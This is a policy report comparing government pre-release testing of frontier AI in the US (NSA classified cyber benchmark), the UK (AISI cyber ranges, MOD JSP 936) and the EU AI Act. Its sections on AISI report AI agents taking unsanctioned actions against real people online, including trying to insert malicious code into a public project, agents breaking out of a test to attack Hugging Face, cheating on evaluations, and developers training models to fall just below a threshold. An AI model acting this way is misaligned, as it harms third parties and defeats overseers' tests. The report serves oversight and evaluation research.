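The access clause applies to models that are already covered, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it is covered. A developer without cleared staff and secure computers cannot run a classified benchmark, so the NSA presumably needs access before the 30 days begin. The order does not specify how the NSA gets this access, or whether developers must supply a version without safeguards.

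### The draft Trump did not sign

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. According to Lawfare, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft the day before, then cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that the order "could've been a blocker" (Gold and Holmes, 2026, *White House postpones executive order on AI*).

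Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a leaked draft that would have let developers give the government access to a model up to 90 days before its wider release. Some companies wanted about 14 days, according to Gold and Holmes. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the signed order shortened the period to 30 days but kept the main structure, including the classified review.

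The two periods end at different events, so the public does not necessarily get a model 60 days sooner under the signed order. If the government took its full 30 days and trusted partners then had exclusive access for another 60, the public would still wait 90 days. The change matters more to the testers, because 30 days is plenty of time to run a fixed set of tasks but short for designing new tests when a model does something unexpected.

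Government testers may need less help from AI companies than they used to. A former official told CyberScoop, in *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, that earlier tests involved "a lot of hand holding" by companies, which explained what they expected a model to do, but that officials now felt ready to test models themselves. If so, the government has become better at assessing models, because testers who rely on the developer's explanation tend to look for problems where the developer expects them.

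President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make companies with sufficiently capable models share their own safety test results, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Trump repealed it in January 2025. His own order asks developers for the model itself, which is much more useful to a tester than the developer's results, but developers can refuse.

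### How voluntary the test is

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, clearance or permits for new models. The White House also denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models at all. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes the White House as saying that such overreach "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

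However, the clause limits only section 3, and the order leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. According to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the framework, the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the export directive that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. The government had never before used this export power to control access to an AI model.

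At first, Anthropic could restore access to Mythos 5 only for "trusted partners" that government agencies had designated. The government did not publish the partners' names or the criteria for choosing them. It lifted the export controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy also believes that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. These claims come from one side in a lawsuit, but press reports also describe the restrictions on Anthropic and the delay of OpenAI's model.

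A developer can therefore decline the test without violating the order, but it knows what Commerce did to Anthropic. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that thinks the NSA misjudged its model could not sue under the order, and neither could a hospital that officials turned down as a trusted partner.

### A framework for participants only

On 3 August, a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. The benchmark and thresholds were classified but the framework was not, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The official still declined to describe it, saying that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft.

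Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that only companies in the process would see the details. The order does not require publication, but secrecy puts other companies at a disadvantage. A start-up whose next model might cross the threshold cannot find out what security measures it would need or how long a review might take. Allied governments do not know whether they could become trusted partners.

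Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to all models. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) explains that, besides testing models, the NSA wants to acquire the newest ones for its own work, and that a separate directive in June required intelligence agencies to get the most capable models to their staff quickly. Kosiba did not confirm whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model.

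The agency is therefore both an examiner and a potential customer. The order allows for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but any limits would be in the unpublished framework or in agreements with the companies.

ExecutiveGov also reports that the White House told leading developers in August that the programme would exclude open-weight models. Officials may have wanted to avoid slowing American open models while Chinese developers release theirs without waiting. But testing before release would be most useful for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

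### Thirty withheld records

Protect Democracy requested the framework from four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It wanted to see the framework's text and legal basis, and to know who the participants were and how officials chose them. It also asked for the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the administration launched in July, under another section of the order, to collect reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs. It did not ask for the benchmark or the threshold, which it accepted were classified.

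The two sides agreed on a narrower request in September. On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that led the reply, refused to release any of the requested records. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the refusal letter and its index of withheld records.

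| Withheld record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a law on sharing cyber information, and internal or legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal or legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same cyber law, and commercial secrets |

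The national security exemption covers classified information, but in August the official had described the framework as unclassified. Someone may have classified it later, it may contain classified passages, or the official may have been wrong. If only some passages were secret, the government would normally have to release the rest, but it claimed it could not separate them. A judge can settle such a dispute by reading the document in private. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the refusal in the court documents it reviewed in early November.

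The 28 messages are the best public evidence of the first designations. According to the index, they name partners cleared for early access to "a covered model", so officials seem to have treated at least one model as covered. The earliest message predates the framework by five weeks. Its date fits the restricted releases of Mythos 5 and OpenAI's model, but the index does not name any model, give a score or show whether the NSA's director made a formal determination.

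The government said it withheld the partners' names because it had drawn them from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. This suggests that officials mostly choose among organisations that already do business with the developers, a group that is likely to include large banks but may not include rural hospitals.

When asked about the legal basis for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the government pointed only to the draft order of 24 May, so the search apparently found no finished legal opinion. This may not matter much if the arrangement is purely voluntary, because it would then need little legal authority, but it matters more if companies take part because they fear another export directive.

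### The December statement on cryptography

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the National Cyber Director's office and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency issued a joint statement on AI and cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank transfers secret. The statement illustrates how these agencies summarise a secret assessment for the public, although it came from a separate effort to modernise encryption.

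According to The Paypers (2026), US developers had told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". But the agencies expected criminals and foreign adversaries to gain similar capabilities, and urged everyone to upgrade faster.

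The phrase "immediate and widespread" is vague. The statement would be true if a discovery endangered only a few systems today, and also if it would endanger most systems in a year. A hospital's computer staff would need to respond very differently in those two cases. In a separate advisory that day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The agency told operators of national security systems to isolate and monitor anything they could not fix immediately.

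The joint statement did not identify the affected cryptography or give timelines or technical requirements. The accounts by The Paypers and CBS News also do not cover which models made the discoveries, how the agencies checked them or how confident the agencies were in the result.

Two days before the statement, Anthropic had announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on mathematical problems used in encryption. The company said that nobody could yet use it in practice, according to *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, an Associated Press report carried by Arab News. CBS News describes it as a method that quantum computers could use even against post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist them. The agencies were telling everyone to switch to that same encryption. Readers could not tell whether Anthropic's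 result was among the discoveries the agencies had assessed, or whether it changed their advice.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but that he could not yet give all the details. Naming a weak system before its users can repair it would tell attackers where to look, which is a good reason to withhold details. But that reason lasts only until the repair is available, so the agencies could have promised a fuller account by a set date.

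The NSA also has its own interest in such discoveries, because it intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. A weakness in encryption that foreign governments use may be more useful to the agency if it stays unrepaired. Nothing suggests that the NSA withheld any discoveries in this case, and hiding them would be harder because the companies also know about them.

### What secrecy protects

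There is a strong case for keeping the benchmark's tasks secret. If the NSA published them, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by unknowingly collecting them from the internet, and a high score might then reflect memory more than skill. The tasks may also contain attack methods or software flaws that only intelligence agencies know. Hickok, who opposes the order's secrecy, grants that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect.

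There is also some reason to hide the threshold. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to fail just enough tasks to stay below it, release the model without a review, and then restore the missing ability in an update.

These arguments do not apply to everything the administration has withheld. An adversary would learn little from the number of tasks, how often the NSA replaces them, or how many models it has tested and designated. CAISI keeps the tasks in its private test secret but publishes each model's score and margin of error.

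The main objection is that one official may both set the standard and apply it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the authority to catch mistakes. Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to GAO, Congress's audit office. A developer without security clearances might not learn its own model's results.

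Early access is also valuable, which creates room for favouritism. A bank that gets a covered model weeks before its rivals can repair its systems sooner, and its rivals may never learn that it had the advantage. Protect Democracy argues that companies left out cannot know why, and the public cannot know whether influence played a part. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) points to the administration's record of playing companies off against one another for favourable treatment. None of this shows that a partner got its place through connections, but outsiders could not tell if one had.

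Secrecy can also hide gaps in what the test covers. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of an internal test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed reports. Protect Democracy notes that researchers now working on safeguards cannot know whether the government tests for this kind of behaviour. The order mentions only "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning what a model can do. A model that falls just short of the threshold could still be dangerous if it attacks computers without being asked.

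### An invented threshold

Even if the tasks are realistic, the NSA could misclassify models because the test is too short. In a hypothetical example, the NSA designates any model that solves at least 60 per cent of its tasks. A model that would solve 55 per cent of all the tasks the NSA might have chosen should not be designated, but it could reach 60 per cent on a short test by chance.

On a 40-task test, this model would solve 22 tasks on average and needs 24 to reach the threshold, so a little luck is enough. If success on each task is independent, the chance of reaching 24 is the sum over all results from 24 to 40:

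Σ C(40, *k*) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45⁴⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.32

Here C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 40 tasks the model solves. The model has about a 30% chance of passing. On a 400-task test, it would need to solve 240 tasks but would solve 220 on average, so its chance of passing would fall to about 2.5%. The table gives the chance of designation for this model and two others.

| True success rate (invented) | 40 tasks | 400 tasks |
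|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 55% | 32% | 2.5% |
| 65% | 80% | 98% |

The short test also misses models that belong above the threshold. A model with a true rate of 65 per cent would go undesignated about one time in five with 40 tasks, but only about one time in 60 with 400. A wrong designation delays the developer by some weeks, while a missed one could allow a dangerous model to go on sale before defenders have had their head start.

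Outsiders cannot tell which kind of test the NSA uses. A test with forty tasks would not be unusual, since CAISI's benchmark for building attacks covers 41 flaws. However, that benchmark gives partial credit, which makes its scores steadier. Writing hundreds of realistic hacking tasks takes a long time, especially if only people with security clearances may do it.

The scoring rules matter too. If the NSA allowed two attempts at each task and counted either success, and the attempts were independent, the 55 per cent model would solve

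1 − 0.45² ≈ 80 per cent

of the tasks and pass easily. Real attempts at the same task are not independent, because a model that fails once is more likely to fail again, so the true increase would be smaller. But a real attacker can usually try more than once, so there is a good argument for counting repeated attempts. A threshold of 60 per cent therefore means little without the rules for scoring.

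### An outside check on the benchmark

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres to check the evaluation standards. These centres are nonprofits that do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. The Federation names four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

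Such a centre could quickly find the weakness in the invented example by running the benchmark several times on one model and measuring how much the score changes. It could then tell the NSA how many more tasks to add. It could also check whether the tasks resemble real attacks and whether any of the supposedly secret ones are already public.

The centres would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA. The Federation counts their existing work for the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage, but it also means that they would be checking a client's work. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which would appoint the centres and could end their contracts quickly, as it did with its own testing office's contractor support in 2025. This gives any centre that expects to need another contract a reason to soften its criticism.

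The proposal is still worth adopting because a reviewer with a client relationship can catch technical mistakes that nobody else can see. It would be stronger if the centre sent its findings to the NSA and the congressional intelligence committees at the same time, much as the Pentagon's testing office reports to Congress. An Energy Department laboratory could also do the work, since its staff have clearances and it is outside the Pentagon.

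The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money. Having a centre check every model's result would use up part of the 30 days. If the centre instead checked the benchmark when it was new and after each major change, it would delay no releases and still catch a test that is too short.

The Federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The case for secrecy hardly applies to these criteria, because they would reveal nothing about the benchmark. They could cover how many people depend on an organisation's systems, whether it has staff to repair the flaws it finds, and whether it can protect the model from theft. They might also open the programme to developers of free software that many companies use, who, according to Protect Democracy, seem to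 have no way to join at present.

Officials could still apply published criteria unfairly. Publishing the partners' names would make that easier to detect, but it would also tell thieves which organisations have copies of the most capable hacking models or accounts to use them. The agencies could instead publish how many organisations in each sector applied and how many got access. If ten large banks got access and no rural hospital did, Congress could ask why.

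## Britain's AI Security Institute and Defence Ministry rules

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a civilian government body, tests models from the same developers as the NSA. The NSA keeps its hacking test secret, but AISI publishes many of its results, naming the models. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) discloses less about British military AI. It has published rules on who may approve an AI system, but its public account of how the rules work in practice contains no test results.

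### Access by agreement

The government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name on 14 February 2025, according to a note in AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which neither buys weapons nor gathers intelligence. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can test AI for dangers to national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge.

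In cyber security, much of that knowledge lies with GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, and its public-facing arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI and the NCSC publish joint advice for people who defend computer networks. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI's findings also reach "national security partners", without naming them.

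AISI recruited senior staff from Google DeepMind and Oxford, and had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. It now has more than three times as many staff as CAISI and six to eight times its budget, depending on the count.

AISI still depends on developers to give it access to their models. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. AISI also has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In late 2024, AISI and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Developers also let AISI switch off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests.

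AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* set out its publication rule in early 2024. The institute publishes a selection of results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national-security information, and keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. It has been more open about its methods than the rule suggests, releasing its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use and describing its cyber ranges in a research paper. AISI never endorses a model as safe, and its tests are not "government safety certificates", according to AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*.

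### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI began measuring hacking ability in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window. It then moved to capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But each of these tasks tests only one skill.

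AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates an attack on a company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the test. The model gets a standard set of hacking tools and has to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack involves surveying the network, exploiting a weakness, stealing login details, moving from machine to machine and taking a program apart to learn how it works. It has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

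Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. No model can process that much text at once, so the software condenses the earlier part of the record as the attempt goes on.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish one of AISI's ranges. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and also finished "Cooling Tower", a second range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The April version had got stuck in that range's ordinary office network, so its failure revealed little about its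 ability to attack industrial equipment.

A model has to be very reliable to finish such a long chain. If it completes each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent and equally hard, it completes all 32 with probability *p*³². Then

0.963³² ≈ 0.30 and 0.984³² ≈ 0.60.

Raising the success rate of each step from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent would therefore double the success rate of the whole attack. Real steps differ in difficulty, but a modest gain in reliability can still look like a sudden leap in ability.

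Some of the difference between the two versions may also be due to chance. Together they succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, the later version would still have six or more of those nine successes about 18 per cent of the time. The evidence that Mythos Preview can complete the attack is much stronger than the evidence that the later version is twice as good at it as the earlier one.

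### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also uses shorter tasks to track progress. It records or estimates how long a human expert takes over each task, then finds the longest tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. If this limit is one hour, the model can do most tasks that take an expert an hour, though it may be faster or slower than the expert.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* recounts. If the length doubles every *T* months, it grows each year by a factor of

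2^(12/*T*).

The first estimate implies 2.8-fold growth a year and the second 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether a faster trend has begun, and two models are too few to establish one.

According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the measure also limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. That is a fortieth of the allowance on the range. AISI has since found that a higher allowance changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. A well-funded attacker would not be held to the 2.5 million limit, so the trend probably understates what the best models can do.

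AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The gap was wider on the ranges than on the short tasks, which suggests that open models have more trouble sustaining a long attack.

In July 2026 AISI and CAISI assessed another open-weight model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models. AISI published the joint findings on its site the month after the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing assessments. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls, concludes that autonomous attacks on weakly defended company networks are no longer limited to a few closed models. According to the paper, AISI had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary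 customer would find them less useful for hacking than the comparison implies. The paper also notes as a limitation that Kimi K3's overall score rests on a single benchmark.

### What the ranges leave out

The network in "The Last Ones" has no defenders watching it and little of the security software that many companies use, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, vulnerable and weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. That description may fit a hospital with outdated software and no night staff, but probably not a large bank.

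*AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tested models on ranges that include defences on individual computers. The models exploited real flaws in web software and altered some of their attacks to get past the defences. But their results varied widely between runs, they struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in, and they left warning signs when defences were active. The lab calls them "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". The two sets of results are compatible, since a model that can cross an undefended network may still trigger alerts on a defended one. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and people or software that respond during the attack.

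AISI needs harder cyber ranges because even a realistic exercise no longer separates the best models well once they can finish it. Scores can also mislead when a model takes a shortcut. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Testers therefore have to check what a model did as well as how often it succeeded.

### A test that reached strangers

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations acted against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human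 maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

The figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3 per cent. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would do so elsewhere. Some agents reused material that earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not independent. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its scope, but other agents went out of bounds with correct instructions.

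AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters, and it did both to learn what a capable attacker could do with the models. It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and admits that it did not reassess that risk quickly enough as the models improved. Its general security monitoring flagged the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

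The people the agents approached had not agreed to take part in a government experiment. A state tester gets models in a more dangerous form than the public does, so it should have to contain them at least as carefully as their developers do. AISI failed to do this, and it was partly luck that an alert volunteer read the code. AISI argues in its defence that the test revealed behaviour people would otherwise have discovered later and in worse circumstances. That justifies running the test, but not running it on the open internet without live monitoring.

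AISI can study such behaviour more safely in simulations. In September 2026, it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

AISI mostly investigated itself. It notified GitHub, the code-sharing site that the agents had used, and contacted other affected parties. It plans an independent review by METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, though the two were still settling the scope when AISI published its report. Anthropic also plans to assess the transcripts, but it has an interest in how people explain its model's behaviour. The METR review would be more convincing if METR could choose which records to examine and publish its conclusions without AISI's approval.

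AISI has promised tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block an action while a test is running, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It published an update on its security changes on 1 October. In this case, a published finding changed a government's own conduct. If an intelligence agency had run the same test in secret, the people affected might never have learned who was responsible.

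### What publication has done

Critics of openness fear that published tests will help attackers. AISI's range results probably give them very little help, since a report that a model completed 22 steps does not explain how to perform any of them. The concern is stronger for a February 2026 paper in which AISI presented an automated technique for finding ways around the safeguards of the best-defended models. Such work could help an attacker if it were published before developers had prepared. When someone finds a software flaw, the usual practice is to tell the maker and allow time for a repair. AISI and the NCSC have studied how to adapt this practice to the safeguards of AI models.

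Nobody seems to have traced an attack to anything AISI has published. This is only weak evidence that its publications haven't helped attackers, because an attacker who learned from one would leave no sign of having read it.

The evidence that AISI's work has improved models is stronger, though it mostly concerns findings that AISI gave to developers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety documents list weaknesses that AISI found in recent models. The companies could have made the same fixes even if AISI had published nothing. Publication helps network defenders, who learn that basic measures such as installing updates promptly are becoming more urgent, and other researchers, who can compare their results with AISI's.

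AISI cannot stop a release through either route. The UK government says the findings help companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions", which leaves the decision with the company.

### What AISI may not be able to say

An institute that needs a company's permission has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. But AISI's July report named both developers and described conduct that reflected badly on their models, which is good evidence that AISI does not withhold all embarrassing findings. AISI also published the finding on GPT-6 Astra.

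What AISI publishes may also be limited in a subtler way, because its publication rule excludes proprietary information and the developer usually knows best what counts as proprietary. Outsiders also cannot tell whether AISI asked for a model and did not get it, received it too late for a proper test, or had to test a version with its safeguards on. AISI could publish those facts for every major release without revealing its test questions. A developer that refused access would then suffer some damage to its reputation, which is about as much pressure as a voluntary system can apply.

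The US government can also block AISI's access to a developer's models. In June 2026 it briefly limited Anthropic's newest models to US citizens. A lasting restriction could shut out British testers even if Anthropic wanted to help them, unless Washington exempted them. AISI could still test open-weight models, but those trail the best closed ones by several months.

### Who signs for military AI

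AISI tests general-purpose models and does not approve weapons. The armed forces follow the MOD directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The ministry first issued it internally, according to its ethics panel's minutes from May 2024, and published the first part that November.

JSP 936 covers more than the American policy on autonomous weapons does. It applies to software that recognises objects in surveillance images, suggests courses of action or plans logistics. A British system like Maven would therefore fall under it, even though a person approves every strike. JSP 936 also covers large language models, which the Pentagon's manual for testing AI leaves out for now. Search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools are exempt.

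Each system's risk owner must judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence for it is good enough. Each main branch of the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure that someone does this work. Each branch's executive board sends a yearly statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. When a system passes from its developers to the unit that will use it, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk.

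The level of approval depends on how officials rate the ethical risk, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The branch concerned, which can delegate the decision |

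Officials rate the risk that remains after safeguards, assuming those safeguards work as intended. This is normal in risk management but awkward for AI that advises people. For example, a targeting tool might pose a severe risk if nobody checked its suggestions. If its sponsors counted on an officer to catch the errors, they could rate the risk as moderate and approve the tool within their own branch. Nobody at the top of the ministry would then examine that assumption, which might be false because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated suggestions too much. Testing how often officers catch planted errors would be a better check than a description of their duties.

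### What counts as evidence

Developers must keep separate sets of data for training the model, for testing it during development and for verification by a separate team. The tests must cover the full range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, including rare cases, and show that it behaves safely outside that range. After an update, testers must check that both old and new abilities work. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, the armed forces must withdraw it until the right level of authority has reviewed it.

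The directive sets no maximum error rate. It only requires evidence to match how much people rely on the system and the consequences of failure. This flexibility is reasonable for rules that cover both personnel software and missiles, but it leaves the risk owner to decide how much evidence is enough, so one officer might accept 30 failure-free trials while another might demand 300.

A system that replaces older software or human judgement may qualify if it performs at least as well overall. This standard is open to Khlaaf and Myers West's objection that AI fails in different ways from people.

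JSP 936 distinguishes between what staff "must" do and what they "should" do, which is recommended but not compulsory. Two provisions that matter a great deal to anyone checking a developer's claims are only recommendations. Large or ethically risky projects "should" have an independent check on ethics, and contracts "should" consider access to the supplier's data and algorithms. According to the cover note, the directive describes an "ideal end state", and many of the tools it relies on are still in development.

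The ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) helps with some of those tools. It has written a short public guide to assurance, which means gathering evidence and using it to argue how far a system can be trusted. It also helped make a set of cards that prompt development teams to discuss ethics. Dstl has its own senior officer for AI, but the laboratory does not appear in the approval table and has no general power to block a system.

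The second part of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for rating ethical risks, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page that accompanies the cards. Readers can therefore learn who signs for a severe risk but not how officials distinguish it from a major one. An enemy should learn little from a rating method, so the ministry could probably publish the toolkit after removing any sensitive examples.

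### What the ministry says about practice

MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first statements from the senior officers. Seventeen organisations had nominated these officers by October 2025. The ministry describes its work as "at a formative stage". The most serious problem overall was a shortage of qualified people, and the officers asked for more in every statement. Some branches also lacked the knowledge to judge what suppliers offered them, and contract terms varied too much to support thorough checks.

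These admissions are credible because they are unflattering to the ministry. The ministry's more positive conclusion, that oversight matches the amount of AI in use, is harder to assess. The public summary does not name any system that a senior officer questioned, or give the number of systems in each risk class or the number the ministry withdrew. The senior officers do not test or certify anything. In the closing section, the ministry promises to act on the report's recommendations, but the published version does not list them.

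*AI Assurance in UK Defence*, an outside paper by Cockburn and Farrow (2026), examines the practical challenges that the directive's requirements create. Urgent purchases are one likely difficulty, because soldiers may need equipment within weeks, which leaves little time to collect independent test data. The ministry's ethics panel heard in May 2024 that the process for these purchases might have to change when AI is involved, according to minutes published by MOD (2024).

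A House of Lords committee reported on AI in weapon systems, and a House of Commons report dealt with the shortage of AI expertise in defence that the senior officers also describe. The government replied to both. But the yearly statements go to a civil servant, and the ministry has published only a summary of them. The ministry's report mentions no check of the underlying evidence by the National Audit Office, which audits government departments for Parliament. JSP 936 also creates no counterpart to DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office.

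A committee could still learn a lot without secret details. It could ask how many systems the ministry has placed in each risk class, how many have lost approval after an update, and how often a risk owner has rejected a supplier's evidence. Security-cleared staff from the audit office could then examine a sample of the files and report whether the evidence supported the ratings.

Frontier models will make it harder to keep civilian and military testing separate. If a British military headquarters adopted a commercial language model, AISI might already know how the model behaves with its filters off, and the ministry would know which documents and decisions the model would handle. JSP 936 requires tests in the setting where a system will operate, so AISI's results could not replace the ministry's own, but the ministry's testers could use them to decide what to test first. *Laying the Groundwork*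 recommends supplier questionnaires from AISI's parent department but does not mention AISI.

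## The European Union's AI law and its exemption for defence

In the United States and Britain, government testers usually need a developer's consent to examine a model before release. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, makes cooperation compulsory in the European Union (EU). Since August 2026, it has allowed the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to demand documents from developers, test their models and fine them. The act does not apply to military AI, so the AI Office cannot use these powers to investigate a targeting system.

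### What the exemption covers

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems in so far as someone sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to *Article 2* in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the act. The exemption applies regardless of who does the work, so a private company that analyses satellite images for an army's target list is also exempt.

The act does not define military, defence or national security purposes. Before it passed, ECNL (2022), a civil-society group, looked for guidance in the EU's treaties and found that one article mentions military implications "or" those in the area of defence, which suggests that the two can differ. National security is even harder to define. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, points out that national security is difficult to separate from public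 security, which includes ordinary police work.

The article also argues that the exemption contradicts earlier EU case law. In the best-known of these rulings, from 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied when governments made telecoms companies hand over customers' data for national security. The AI Act instead exempts private companies along with the agencies they work for. A future ruling could therefore narrow the exemption.

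### One program, two customers

A company might sell both a country's police force and its army a program that matches faces in recorded video to a watch list. The act's preamble covers such mixed cases, and whether the act applies depends on the purpose.

| Invented situation | Does the act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company sells one version to both customers | Yes, to the company |
| The police use it to look for suspects | Yes |
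| The army uses the same version to guard a base abroad | No |
| The police borrow the army's copy to look for suspects | Yes |
| The company makes a separate version only for armies | No, for that version |

The company has to follow the act's rules for the shared version because it also sells that version to the police. The rules for high-risk systems such as this one will require accuracy tests, records and human oversight, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

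The army would benefit from those tests as long as it used the same version and settings. But if it lowered the program's cut-off score to get more matches, the act would not require anyone to check how many of the extra matches were wrong.

Soldiers patrolling railway stations after a terrorist attack might use the program to look for suspects. The act would apply if this counted as law enforcement, but not if it counted as national security. The government that sent the soldiers would decide first which it was, and nobody could challenge that decision without knowing that the soldiers had used the program.

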